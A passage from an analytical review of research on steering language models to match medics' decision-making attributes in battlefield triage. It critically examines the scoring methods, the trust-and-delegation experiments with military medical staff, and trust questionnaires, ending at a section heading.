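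A language model can give different answers to the same question, so Hu and colleagues sampled several answers and held a vote, a method they call weighted self-consistency. The model answers five times under the target's instructions, and each answer adds a vote to the chosen option. It also answers five times under the opposite instructions, and each of those answers subtracts a vote from the chosen option.

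In an invented example, the target is high moral desert. Under the high instructions the model picks the thief three times and the other person twice, and under the low instructions it picks the thief all five times. Subtracting the low picks from the high picks gives the thief 3 − 5 = −2 and the other person 2 − 0 = 2. The system therefore treats the other person first, even though the model mostly picked the thief under the high instructions. The vote selects the option that the instructions push the model towards, and cancels any preference the model shows under both sets. However, a single stray answer can decide the result. If the model had picked the thief four times out of five under the high instructions, the other person would still have won, by 1 to −1.

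### The 62 scenarios

In 2024, Hu and colleagues tested whether four open models, all far weaker than today's, could match a target profile in 62 triage scenarios. An answer counted as correct if its label matched the target level. The 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 performed best.

| Llama 2 13B | High targets | Low targets |
|---|---|---|
| No target | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| One answer under the target's instructions | 79.6% | 76.1% |
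| Five answers under the target's instructions | 79.5% | 75.8% |
| Five answers for, five against | 83.0% | 86.4% |

Asking five times instead of once made a difference only when the opposing answers were also counted. How well the method works also depends on the model. Even with the full vote, Falcon 7B scored 46.5 per cent on high targets and 48.9 per cent on low ones.

When a scenario has one high option and one low option, a model that ignores the setting gives the same answer for both targets and is right about one of them. The starting average of about 50 per cent is therefore not a sign that the model was guessing. The average over both targets rises above 50 per cent only if the model changes its choice in the right direction. Llama's final average of 84.7 per cent means, roughly, that correct switches outnumbered wrong ones by 69 scenarios in 100, which is twice the 34.7-point gain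 over 50 per cent.

The cognitive scientists who wrote the scenarios meant the labels to be obvious to anyone who knew the definitions. That is reasonable for checking whether a model can apply a definition, but it makes the test easy, and the test doesn't use any medic's actual choices. A score of 86 per cent therefore means that the model mostly agreed with those scientists about what each option stood for.

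The scenarios were also spread unevenly, with 21 for utilitarianism and three for protocol focus. The overall score weights each attribute equally, so in a single run one answer about protocol focus moves it by 5.6 percentage points, while one about utilitarianism moves it by 0.8. Some labels may also be wrong, as *DecisionFlow* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports "frequent alignment errors" in the original 62 scenarios.

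### Letting the model score and a formula choose

*ALIGN*, the software behind the thief demonstration, lets researchers compare models and methods on the same scenarios. Its developers reran the 62 scenarios with newer models, asking each question once. When the models were given a description of the target profile, their average scores ranged from 65.7 to 75.3 per cent. Size didn't help much. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, scored 74.1 per cent, while Mistral 7B, with about 7 billion, scored 75.0.

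The best result, 82.6 per cent, came from Kaleido, a model trained specifically on human values. Kaleido estimates how far each option supports or opposes a value, and a simple rule then picks the option whose score is nearest the target. Kaleido got every protocol question right, but on fairness it scored 50 per cent, the same as a system that ignores the setting.

Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, applied the same division of labour to general-purpose models. Their method, few-shot comparative regression, handles one attribute at a time. The model reads a definition, five similar scenarios with their scores, and all the options for the new scenario side by side. It writes its reasoning and gives each option a score from 0 to 1. The system then computes the distance between each option's scores s and the target values t, over all the attributes i:

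d = √ Σ (sᵢ − tᵢ)²

The option with the smallest distance from the target is selected. The scores stay the same when the target changes, so nobody has to query the model again. The model's own preferences also have less influence, because it never picks an option.

When the options are extreme, the rule can turn a mild tendency into a fixed one. Suppose the target for moral desert is 0.6, and the model scores treating the thief at 0.1 and treating the other person at 0.9. The distances from the target are 0.5 and 0.3, so the system always treats the other person first in such cases, even if the target came from a medic who favours the more deserving patient in only 60 per cent of them.

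Adams and colleagues tested comparative regression on 336 moral questions from an internet forum and 500 requests to a chatbot. Annotators had labelled the replies to the forum questions on six moral values, such as care and loyalty, and the replies to the chatbot requests on five qualities, such as helpfulness. Each target included between one and all of these attributes. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama, comparative regression chose the right reply to 58.9 per cent of the moral questions, against 54.8 per cent for describing the target in words. On the chatbot requests, the figures were 68.4 and 57.2 per cent. Picking at random would get at most half right, so the improvement on moral questions is real but small. Both methods generally did worse as the target included more attributes.

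Part of the difficulty is that language models rate values inconsistently. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) had several models rate how strongly the same texts supported or opposed a value. For 48 per cent of the texts, some models gave a positive rating and others a negative one. The figure fell to 29 per cent when the models ranked texts against each other, which supports Adams and colleagues' decision to show all the options at once.

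*DecisionFlow* breaks the decision into steps. The model lists the facts about each option, such as how the patient was injured and how likely he is to survive. It then weights each fact from 0 to 1 by its relevance to the target attribute, discards those below a cut-off, and adds up the rest. To test the method, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write ten variants of each of the 62 scenarios. They also corrected the originals and kept the best 200 after checking them by hand. The table gives the results for GPT-4o.

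| Method | High targets | Low targets |
|---|---|---|
| No target | 85.5% | 14.5% |
| Target in the prompt | 88.0% | 22.0% |
| Target in the prompt, reasoning first | 87.0% | 47.0% |
| Majority of three answers | 89.0% | 49.5% |
| DecisionFlow | 90.5% | 68.0% |

GPT-4o strongly favours the high options, and telling it to aim low barely changes its choices. DecisionFlow corrects much of this, but there are two reasons to discount its lead. The voting method it was compared with counts only answers given for the target, whereas Hu and colleagues found that the gain came from the answers given against it. DecisionFlow's result also depends on the cut-off. Its score on low targets was 68.0 per cent at 0.3, the value Chen and colleagues used, but 30.5 per cent at 0.1 and 37.5 per cent at 0.5. These figures come from the same 200 scenarios, so 0.3 may work less well on new ones.

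### Moderate and mixed targets

Most of these triage tests use only high or low target levels, but many people are in between. Mainali, Sureshbabu and colleagues (2025), in *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices*, reran the weighted vote with GPT-4 and GPT-5. The models chose among four insurance plans for three invented people with risk tolerances of 0, 0.5 and 1. They answered the same 1,000 test questions for each person.

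GPT-5 picked the right plan 89.5 per cent of the time and GPT-4 89.2 per cent. Both were nearly perfect for the two extreme people and much weaker for the moderate one. If GPT-5 scored close to 100 per cent for both extreme people, it must have scored around 70 per cent for the moderate one. An older type of program, which looks up similar cases among 5,000 labelled examples, also scored 89.2 per cent overall and did better for the moderate person.

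Mainali and colleagues suspect that ordinary language is the obstacle, because it is hard to describe a moderate attitude to risk without using the words for the extremes. The vote may add to the problem, because answers generated from the instructions for both extremes counted against a plan for the moderate person, so any plan that suited both a moderate person and a cautious one lost votes. GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored similarly, which suggests that a stronger model alone would not solve this.

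Kim and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They asked each model to answer 500 questions as someone who holds or rejects a particular value, either strongly or slightly, and covered 32 values. Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash shifted their answers a lot, both toward and away from the values. Claude Sonnet 4 shifted its answers little, and stayed close to its usual answers when told to reject benevolence.

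Conflicting targets were even harder to match. When Kim and colleagues set five values at once, the one with the strongest positive setting dominated, and negative settings mostly weakened a value without reversing it. A model told to value universalism strongly and reject benevolence strongly ended up roughly neutral on benevolence. This matters for triage because a real medic has a position on every attribute, and some of those positions will conflict. The newest model in these matching tests is GPT-5, from August 2025. Companies have since released much stronger models, which may follow mixed instructions better.

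### Matching real people

The triage tests described so far used targets that researchers made up. McVay and colleagues, the programme's evaluation team, also used targets taken from real participants. They report that aligned systems matched their targets significantly better than the baseline system did on each of the four attributes tested individually (merit focus, affiliation focus, personal safety, and search or stay), on several made-up two-attribute profiles, and on four-attribute profiles of real participants. The results held for different underlying models, including Mistral and DeepSeek.

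This is the most relevant evidence that the method works for its intended purpose. The gap between aligned and baseline systems was also larger than the variation in people's own attribute scores, so it is not trivial. But the baseline has no information about the person, so beating it shows that the setting helps, not that the system closely matches the person.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between a model changing its answers when given a target and moving closer to the people the target describes. Only a comparison with independent evidence about those people can show that the model has moved closer to them. The review takes the distance between the baseline model and the person, then subtracts the distance between the model given the target and the person. A positive result means the target brought the model closer to the person.

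A system can move in the right direction and still end up further from its target profile. The medic, for example, picks the life-maximising option 80 per cent of the time. A baseline that picks it half the time is 0.073 bits from her on the divergence measure used for profiles. If engineers set the system to a high level and it then picks that option every time, the distance grows to 0.108 bits, so the improvement is 0.073 − 0.108 = −0.035 bits.

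Opinion surveys can test models against large numbers of real answers. Kim and colleagues built value profiles for 22 groups of Americans from 5 per cent of the survey data, then asked models to predict each group's most common answer to other questions. Qwen3 32B was right 56.6 per cent of the time when told only which group it was, and 59.1 per cent when given the profile. For Phi-4, a smaller model, accuracy rose from 51.2 to 55.7 per cent. Survey questions often have more than two answers, so these scores aren't comparable with those on the triage scenarios. Still, these gains of a few percentage points are much smaller than those from the same kind of prompting when scenario authors supply the labels.

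### The same choice for different reasons

An example from *DecisionFlow* shows that a choice matching the target can reveal little about the reasoning behind it. After a bombing at a festival, a paramedic can save only one of two people. A young woman has severe fractures and may die even with treatment, while the suspected bomber has stopped breathing but would probably recover. With the target set to high utilitarianism, ordinary step-by-step reasoning and DecisionFlow both selected the suspected bomber. The step-by-step answer relied mainly on the possibility that he could give the police information that might prevent further attacks, while the DecisionFlow answer added up how urgent each patient's condition was and how likely each was to survive.

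Both answers earn full marks, but a medic who would save the bomber because he has the better chance of survival might be appalled by the first argument. The two arguments would lead to different choices if the young woman had the better chance and the bomber still had something to tell the police. A system that matches the medic for the wrong reason will fail on cases like that, and the test will not reveal this unless it includes some. Reading the model's explanations helps only partly because, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge, they may not reflect how the model reached its answers.

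Changes that have nothing to do with morality can alter a language model's choice. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that renaming the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" affected models' answers, and concluded that earlier findings about the moral views of language models do not stand. Researchers can guard against this by repeating each probe with the options renamed and reordered. If a model's match with the target profile disappears under these changes, the match did not reflect shared values.

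Other researchers have begun to test moral reasoning directly. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) builds on a distinction that Haas and colleagues drew earlier that year between moral performance, which means producing acceptable answers, and moral competence, which means producing them for morally appropriate reasons. A model may imitate moral reasoning without having stable commitments, which Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem. Their paper appeared in *Nature*, according to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of them works. They argue that proof of competence would probably be the best evidence that a system will behave reliably at scale.

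Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, split moral competence into five abilities: spotting the morally relevant facts, weighing them, giving reasons for them, reaching a coherent judgement, and noticing when information is missing. They object that most tests use scenarios in which the relevant facts are already picked out. In their experiments, six models generally did better than lay people on such scenarios, but several did worse than lay people when the relevant facts were buried among irrelevant ones. The 62 triage scenarios also have the relevant facts already picked out, which would not be the case in a field hospital.

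Later results are more favourable to the models. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) argues that open-ended questions don't bring out everything a model can contribute. When leading models wrote marking schemes for analysing moral cases, they included 83 to 89 per cent of the considerations in schemes written by people. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) added morally irrelevant noise to cases. This changed the number of relevant features that eight models listed, but the content of their lists stayed much the same. These results concern whether a model notices what matters. Two medics who notice the same things can still weigh them differently, so a competent model could be a poor match for either.

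Moral competence and matching a target profile may even conflict. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes one obstacle identified by Haas and colleagues, that a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives and may have no stable standpoint of its own. This is a problem for testing moral competence, but it makes it possible to build a system that matches different commanders, since a model with firm moral commitments would be harder to match to some of them.

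A model should resist some targets. The instructions for low fairness in the original triage test tell the model to favour people of high social status and members of its own group, and add that "your reasoning should reflect your prejudices". A model that insisted on treating patients equally lost a point. Chen and colleagues call GPT-4o's lean towards high targets a bias. That is true for some attributes, such as moral desert, where a low target only means treating patients by medical need. For fairness, however, a hospital would want the same lean. An overall matching score counts both kinds of resistance as errors, so anyone choosing a system for real patients would need separate results for each attribute and would have to decide beforehand which targets the system should refuse.

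## Experiments on whether the alignment score predicts trust

A system that matches a commander's profile is useful to her only if she will hand decisions to it. In the Moment's researchers tested whether alignment predicts trust by showing medical staff the decisions of several unnamed decision-makers and asking which ones they trusted. Their first structured experiment found no significant link between alignment and trust. Later experiments found a modest link, after the researchers changed the scenarios, the systems and how they computed the score.

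### A blind comparison

DARPA sketched the design in its 2022 call. In its fullest form it has four steps:

1. A participant answers probes, and the researchers compute her attribute profile.
2. They choose one system whose profile is close to hers (the aligned system) and one whose profile is far from it (the misaligned system), and add the baseline system.
3. She reads how each of the three decided a set of triage cases, without learning who or what made the decisions.
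4. She rates her trust in each decision-maker, and says which of two she would rather delegate to.

DARPA wanted to hide the source so that participants' feelings about machines would not sway them. The precaution makes sense, since *Who is more trustworthy?* found that people trusted triage by a human doctor more than triage by an AI. The call also proposed including an experienced human's decisions. Researchers could then check whether participants preferred human decisions even without a label.

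Cohn and colleagues used a language model with instructions for a high or low level of an attribute. They also used a case-based reasoner, a program that looks up earlier triage decisions in similar cases and adapts them to the target profile. Participants saw only the decisions, without scores or explanations.

### From no link to a link for one attribute

The dry run had 32 participants, including military medics, emergency physicians, nurses and civilian paramedics. They worked through text and virtual reality scenarios that measured volume of life and quality of life. Cohn and colleagues had tuned the systems to 14 to 16 different targets, and they analysed the ratings with linear mixed-effects models, a form of regression that can account for some participants rating more generously than others. Alignment did not significantly predict trust for either attribute.

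A null result from 32 people is weak evidence that no link exists. If each person had given one rating, a correlation would have needed to be at least about 0.35 for significance, and a study of that size would miss a true correlation of 0.22 more than 75% of the time. Participants rated more than one decision-maker, which makes an effect easier to detect, but the study could still have missed a modest one.

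Cohn and colleagues attributed the result to sparse profiles, unclear scenarios and systems exposed to too narrow a range of situations. In the next study, besides shortening the scenarios and adding the severity estimates, they showed participants the options each decision-maker had rejected and tried a new way of building distributions from a few answers.

Adding the unchosen options was sensible, because knowing that a medic treated the woman reveals little about his priorities unless one also knows that the man was the alternative. After the changes, the aligned and baseline systems differed more in their behaviour. For volume of life, alignment now predicted both trust and willingness to delegate, but the results for quality of life remained weak or inconsistent.

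Because so much changed at once, nobody can tell which change produced the link. The severity estimates may explain why it appeared only for volume of life, the attribute concerned with who is likely to survive. The estimates are directly relevant to survival but give much less information about how well a survivor will function afterwards. Participants could therefore easily see whether a decision-maker was following the odds of survival, but it was harder to see whether it took recovery into account.

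### Rescoring the same answers

Cohn and colleagues then stopped using experts to give each option a fixed score on the attribute. They replaced the experts with a larger group, the calibration population, who completed simple trade-off tasks as well as the full triage scenarios. The researchers used this group's answers to estimate how likely people at each level of an attribute were to choose each option. They could then infer a new participant's level from her choices.

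Suppose, for example, that in one probe, 90 per cent of people who are high on quality of life choose the casualty with the better prospects of recovery, as do 80 per cent of people who are low on it. In a second probe, the figures are 60 and 20 per cent. Under fixed scoring, choosing that casualty could earn the same credit in both probes. Under the new method, the choice counts for little in the first probe and much more in the second. If high and low people are equally common, it raises the chance that the participant is high from 50 to 53 per cent in the first probe (0.9 / 1.7) and to 75 per cent in the second (0.6 / 0.8).

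The researchers used this method to reanalyse the study they had just finished, without collecting new responses from participants. Alignment now predicted trust and willingness to delegate for both attributes.

There is a fair case for the new scores, because the method infers attributes from people's actual choices and doesn't use their trust ratings. But Cohn and colleagues developed the method because quality of life was "underperforming", and they judged it partly by whether it predicted trust better. If a team keeps revising a score until it gets a good result, that result will sometimes be a fluke. Cohn and colleagues tested two attributes in three rounds, which makes six tests. If no link existed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5 per cent threshold would be 26 per cent. The tests were not independent, because the rescored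 ones reused the same trust ratings, so the true figure is different but still well above 5 per cent.

Revising the score in this way may also make it less valid. The original scores for quality of life may have measured that attribute correctly, and people may not care much whether a decision-maker shares their view of it. If so, the weak result was correct, and changing the score until a link with trust appeared would have hidden it. Testing this requires fixing the scoring rule, the probes and the analysis before recruiting new participants.

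### The study of 64 military medical staff

McVay and colleagues recruited 75 new participants, 52 of them combat medics, from the Virginia Air National Guard and the US Army's 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii, and report results for 64. The attributes were merit focus, affiliation focus, personal safety, and search or stay. Because these don't include volume of life or quality of life, the study tests the general claim that alignment predicts trust but cannot confirm the rescored results for those two attributes.

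The researchers selected the most and least aligned targets for each participant, and asked participants to rate their trust in the aligned, baseline and misaligned systems. The table shows the results alongside DARPA's preliminary targets from 2022.

| Measure | Phase 1 target | Phase 2 target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of the aligned system over the baseline | 60% | 85% in the call's table, 80% in its text | 85% |
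| Link between alignment score and trust rating | Intraclass correlation of 0.3 | Intraclass correlation of 0.5 | r = .22 for single attributes, .23 for several |

The aligned system did as well on delegation as the programme had hoped. The analysis covered 256 choices, four per person. The margin of error is about 4 percentage points if each person's choices were independent, and about 9 if each person made the same choice all four times. Either way, the preference is far above 60 per cent.

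According to a footnote in DARPA's call, the goals were motivated by research on how accurately triage nurses assign patients to levels of urgency. That research offers no reason to think that a system is ready for use once 80 per cent of professionals prefer it to another machine.

McVay and colleagues also report an odds ratio of 2.75, meaning that each one-unit rise in alignment multiplied the odds of the preference by that amount. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a preference of 85 per cent means odds of about 5.7 to 1. Starting from 85 per cent, a one-unit rise would lift the preference to about 94 per cent, and a one-unit fall would lower it to about 67 per cent. McVay and colleagues do not define the unit in the presentation. If it is the whole range of the score from 0 to 1, few real pairs of systems would differ by that much.

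The trust results are harder to compare with their target, because r and the intraclass correlation are different statistics. The ordinary correlation, r, measures whether two quantities rise and fall together, whatever their units. The intraclass correlation, in its simplest form, also measures whether their values match. Suppose three systems have alignment scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and a participant's trust ratings for them, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The points lie on a rising straight line, so r is 1, but the intraclass correlation is about zero because the trust ratings are all higher than the alignment scores and closer together.

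With two measures and a reasonable number of ratings, the intraclass correlation can hardly exceed r. A correlation of .22 or .23 therefore suggests that the study missed both the Phase 1 target of 0.3 and the Phase 2 target of 0.5. DARPA described 0.25 to 0.4 as a medium correlation for measures of trust, so these results are just below medium. Chance could explain the shortfall from 0.3. The single-attribute result comes from 189 ratings and, if these were independent, is consistent with a true correlation between about .08 and .35.

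Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes with variation in the other. Here r is .22 and its square is about .05, so alignment accounts for roughly 5 per cent of the variation in trust ratings. If both measures follow bell curves and one picks two ratings at random, the better-aligned system will have the higher trust rating about 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

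Some of the unexplained variation is measurement noise, which makes any real link look weaker than it is. Suppose repeating either measurement would give results that correlate at 0.6 with the first set. The correlation between noise-free versions of the two would then be .22 / .6, or about .37, and alignment would account for 13 per cent of the variation in trust, which is an improvement but still leaves most of it unexplained.

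A score can be weakly related to trust and still go with an 85 per cent preference, because some people trust more easily than others. For example, two participants might rate an aligned and a baseline system on a five-point scale. One trusts easily and gives them 5 and 4, while the other is wary and gives them 2 and 1. Both prefer the aligned system, so the preference is 100 per cent. But the correlation between alignment and trust across the four ratings is only .32, because most of the variation is between the two people. A forced choice removes such differences, since each person compares the two systems by her own standard. It is therefore the better guide to which of two systems a medic will prefer, while the correlation is the better guide to how much she will trust the one she gets.

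### Other tests from the same programme

Amy Summerville and Alice Leung, who worked on the 64-person study, have also published related work with other colleagues. Summerville, Marti and colleagues (2025) presented the approach in a four-page conference paper in May, *A Proof-of-Concept Validation of Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes for Trustworthy AI*. *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025), a journal article published in October, reported two studies. In the first, alignment between decision-makers predicted trust across six attributes in a mass-casualty scenario. The second made the medical details more realistic and added two types of AI decision-maker. Alignment again predicted trust, as well as willingness to use the AI.

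Six attributes are more than any of the other experiments covered, and a second study with the same outcome makes a fluke less likely. But the journal article and the 64-person study share researchers, so they do not independently confirm each other. No team without a stake in the method has repeated the experiment yet.

The British trial of October 2025 comes closer to an outside test, although it borrowed the American hardware and methods. Dstl measured quality of life and quantity of life alongside merit focus and affiliation focus, so the trial could provide the new test that the rescored attributes need. An AI then played a lead medic whose attributes either matched the participant's or clashed with them. Participants reviewed the medic's responses and decided whether they would delegate to it, and the researchers told them only afterwards that it was an AI. Dstl's account of March 2026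 gives no results, and Langford reported in *AI tested to support battlefield medical decisions* that the analysis was still going on.

### Trust in whoever makes the same choice

A far simpler measure of alignment predicts trust about as well as an attribute profile does. Smith and colleagues recruited 263 people with no medical training, 218 through Reddit and 45 through Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each participant made a triage choice and then saw what a hypothetical decision-maker had chosen in a similar case. For example, both cases might include a child who would have a better quality of life after treatment, but the two children would differ in injury and sex. The alignment score was 1 if the two choices matched and 0 if they were opposite.

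Trust was higher when the choices matched, with an odds ratio of 1.87. For example, if 40 per cent of ratings reached a certain level of trust when the choices clashed, about 55 per cent would reach it when they matched. The correlation between alignment and trust was .15 in the Reddit group and .22 in the smaller group.

These correlations are close to the .22 and .23 that McVay and colleagues obtained with full attribute profiles. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different participants and systems. Still, the similarity raises the possibility that people respond to whether a decision-maker chose as they would have, and that the profile adds little beyond predicting that agreement.

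The trust survey may also have created some of the link between alignment and trust. According to Smith and colleagues, participants rated statements about the decision-maker's trustworthiness and about its alignment with their own approach to decisions. People who have just seen a choice like their own will naturally agree that the decision-maker thinks as they do. If that answer counts towards trust, the alignment score is partly predicting another measure of alignment.

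The study also tested explanations. One group saw the reasons for each choice, a second could reveal them by pressing a button, and a third got none. The effect of explanations did not differ significantly between people who agreed with the decision-maker and people who disagreed (p = .89 and p = .36 for the two interaction terms). The data therefore do not support Smith and colleagues' conclusion that explanations had the greatest effect on people who already agreed, or their suggestion that explanations reinforce trust without creating it.

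The estimates even lean the other way. A visible explanation raised the odds of a higher trust rating by about 48 per cent when participants disagreed with the choice and by about 11 per cent when they agreed, but both figures are too uncertain to support a conclusion. The overall effect of withholding explanations was also not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.64, p = .10). The study supports the conclusion that people trust decision-makers who choose as they do, but it does not settle whether explanations increase trust.

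People may have good reasons for this preference. *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* found a similar effect when an AI judged wrongdoing, and points out that favouring verdicts that fit one's beliefs can be rational. A medic who is usually right about injuries should think better of a colleague who reaches the same assessment. When the choice depends on priorities, agreement suggests shared aims rather than skill. A commander has reason to want a delegate who would pursue the same aims in her absence.

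### When people can keep the decision

An experiment from outside the programme let participants reject the decision-maker. For a master's thesis at Arizona State University, *Influence of Goal Alignment on Delegation Decisions to Human and Automated Collaborators*, Lee (2024) asked 132 people to play a doctor who could treat 13 of 20 patients. Each patient had points for profit, relationship with the clinic and severity of illness. The instructions were to collect as many points as possible while keeping relationship points at least 10 above profit points. After making their own selection, participants learned the point totals of a collaborator's selection, but not which patients it contained. They could then keep their own selection or switch to the collaborator's.

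Of the 66 participants whose collaborator followed both instructions, 39 switched, compared with none of the 66 whose collaborator was misaligned. The experiment cannot separate the effect of clashing goals from the effect of a bad recommendation, because the misaligned collaborators had also broken the rule about relationship points. The clinic would lose clients for every point it fell short, so even a participant with no interest in the collaborator's goals would have refused to switch, just to avoid the penalty.

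Even when the collaborator met both goals, 27 of 66 people (41 per cent) kept their own selection. One reason is that many had goals of their own. Lee found that 42 of the 132 participants had aims that were not in the instructions, and 38 of these put the sickest patients first. Several explained that this was a moral matter in any healthcare setting. The "aligned" collaborator therefore followed the instructions but only sometimes shared the participant's goals. Some participants who believed that their collaborator was human accepted the recommendation for reasons that had little to do with goals, such as sparing that person's feelings or helping their career.

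In the Moment's forced choices don't let people keep the decision themselves, which they often want to do. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) let participants reject an AI's help, delegate but verify the result, or delegate fully. They delegated fully in only 48 of 392 trials. They kept some control in 79 per cent of the trials where they reported high trust. They delegated fully despite low trust in only three trials, so trust seems nearly necessary for handing over a decision but far from sufficient.

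A medic who thinks that neither system should decide alone still has to name one, and will probably name the one whose choices are closer to her own. The 85 per cent preference among the 64 military staff therefore does not mean that they would let a machine decide in 85 per cent of cases. Adding "I would decide this myself" to the options would be an easy improvement, although DARPA's delegation target concerns only the preference for an aligned system over a baseline one.

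### What the blind design leaves open

Hiding that the decision-maker is an AI stops participants from rating it lower for being a machine, so the ratings reflect the decisions themselves. But a real commander will know that she is delegating to software. Cohn and colleagues present it as a strength that alignment affected trust "even when users are unaware the decision-maker is an AI". For deployment, the harder question is whether alignment still affects trust when users know. Researchers could test this by telling half of the participants and comparing the two groups.

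The participants also risked nothing, although In the Moment adopted a definition of trust that involves vulnerability. None of them would have to explain a delegate's choice to a family or a court. Cohn and colleagues describe the delegation rating as a behavioural measure, but it records what people say they would do. Real stakes could strengthen or weaken the link between alignment and trust. A medic might care more about shared priorities if lives depended on the decision, or she might care only about competence.

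A more serious problem is that participants may have rated a system highly just because its choices matched their own. In the follow-up to the dry run, Cohn and colleagues trimmed each scenario to the same six probes that participants saw the systems answer, so a participant could compare a system's choices with her own almost line by line. If she gave high marks for matches, alignment would be linked to trust even if she had formed no view of the system's character or of how it would handle a case she had not seen. Researchers could check for this by showing participants a system's decisions only on new kinds of case. They could also count how many of the displayed choices match each participant's own, and test whether the alignment score still predicts trust after controlling for that count.

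The experiments also don't show that a system has to be matched to the individual to gain trust. Cohn and colleagues argue that any variation in trust could be attributed to alignment, because everyone saw the same scenarios and the labels were neutral. But suppose that 90 medics in 100 would treat a victim before his attacker. Those 90 prefer their aligned system, which treats the victim first, to a baseline system that goes by the wounds alone. A system set to the average medic would have pleased the same 90 people without measuring each of them. The kidney surveys suggest this is a realistic worry, because models fitted to different people agreed on about 74 per cent of pairs. The case for measuring each commander depends on people preferring a system matched to them over one matched to their profession, and neither the baseline nor the misaligned system provides that comparison.

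A higher rating also does not show that the trust is deserved. If the theory is right, a surgeon who favours his own unit should give his highest rating to a system that does the same, even where the rule of medical need forbids it, and this would count as a success in the experiments. To test for calibrated trust, researchers would have to include systems that share a participant's priorities but misread injuries or break the law, and see whether the participant trusts them less.

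## Trust questionnaires and public opinion surveys

Most evidence on trust in AI consists of ratings, as in the alignment experiments. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89 per cent of publications measure such trust with questionnaires. Questionnaires suit a definition of trust as willingness to be vulnerable, because that is a state of mind. But a researcher who averages a dozen answers assumes that they all reflect the same state of mind, and this assumption needs checking.

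### From a word list to a score

The most widely used scale comes from Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury, who published it in 2000. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998), in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, a report for the US Air Force, explain how they built it. Earlier questionnaires had started from theories of trust, but this one started from words:

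1. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English described what trust and distrust meant to them, and judged which of 138 words had to do with trust. The researchers ended up with 96 words.
2. Another 120 people rated how closely each word was related to trust or to distrust.
3. Thirty people took the 30 words with the strongest positive or negative links to trust and rated the similarity of every possible pair, 435 in all. Ten of them did so with machines in mind.
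4. The researchers grouped the words that those ten people found similar, and based 12 statements on the groups.

Five statements express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". Seven express trust or familiarity, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is reliable". People rate each statement from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). To get a single score, researchers reverse the distrust answers, so that 7 becomes 1 and 6 becomes 2, then average all 12 answers.

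Some of the groups were odd. The one represented by "The system is reliable" included friendship and love as well as honesty and reliability. Nobody in these studies rated an actual machine, and Jian and colleagues said the scale still needed validating. In *Trust in Automation* (2025), an entry in the HRI Scale Database, which catalogues scales for research on people and robots, expert reviewers add that it is unclear whether anyone tested the finished statements.

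### One dimension or two

Averaging all 12 answers makes sense only if distrust is simply a lack of trust. Jian and colleagues concluded that it was, because words with high ratings for trust had low ratings for distrust. For machines, the correlation was −.95. But a correlation across words shows that "trust" and "distrust" are opposites in English, which doesn't rule out a person feeling both toward the same machine. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of the field, cites studies of online banking and shopping in which trust and distrust coexisted.

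Scharowski and colleagues tested the scale on people's ratings of AI. They showed 1,485 Americans two videos each, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. One system worked well and the other failed badly. The failing chatbot stated that the sky is brown, and the failing car did not seem to slow down for a pedestrian. After each video, viewers filled in the scale, with "AI" in place of "system".

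The researchers then used confirmatory factor analysis, which assumes that a few unseen quantities, called factors, produce the correlations between people's answers. A researcher specifies how many factors there are and which statements belong to each. A program then finds the version of this model that best reproduces the data, and fit indices measure how much mismatch remains. For the first two in the table, lower values mean a better fit.

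| Fit index | Usual standard | One factor | Trust and distrust as two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSEA | below .06 | .157 | .103 |
| SRMR | .08 or less | .085 | .051 |
| CFI | .95 or more | .887 | .952 |

The one-factor model fails on every index. The two-factor model fits clearly better but still misses the RMSEA standard by a wide margin, so it doesn't fully describe the answers either. Scharowski and colleagues advise researchers to report trust and distrust separately, never as one combined total.

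Across viewers, trust and distrust correlated at −.70. Correcting for the reliability of the two scores gives about −.77 (−.70 / √(.94 × .88)), so measurement noise alone cannot explain why the correlation falls short of −1. The study's design also makes the link look stronger than it is. A car that nearly hits someone lowers most viewers' trust and raises their distrust, so the two scores would correlate even if they were otherwise unrelated. Judging from the published averages and spreads, the correlation among people who watched systems that performed equally well was about −.47.

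The wording of the statements could still explain the split. The distrust statements are all negative and the others are all positive, and some people misread negative statements. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this but note that the two scores relate differently to emotions. Positive feelings correlated at .41 with trust and only −.17 with distrust, whereas the two correlations would be similar in size if trust and distrust were opposites. But people who tend to tick high numbers for everything would produce the same pattern, because this pushes every correlation upward. A better test would be to add negative statements about trust, such as "I have no confidence in the AI", and see whether they group with the trust or the distrust statements.

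Whatever the cause of the split, combining trust and distrust into a single score hides useful information. Suppose one medic has never seen a triage system at work and answers 2 to all 12 statements. Another has seen it handle burns well and head injuries badly, so she answers 5 to the trust statements and 6 to the distrust statements. Their combined scores are almost the same, at 3.7 and 3.8, even though the first medic needs a demonstration and the second needs someone to fix how the system handles head injuries.

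### Short forms and present-day AI

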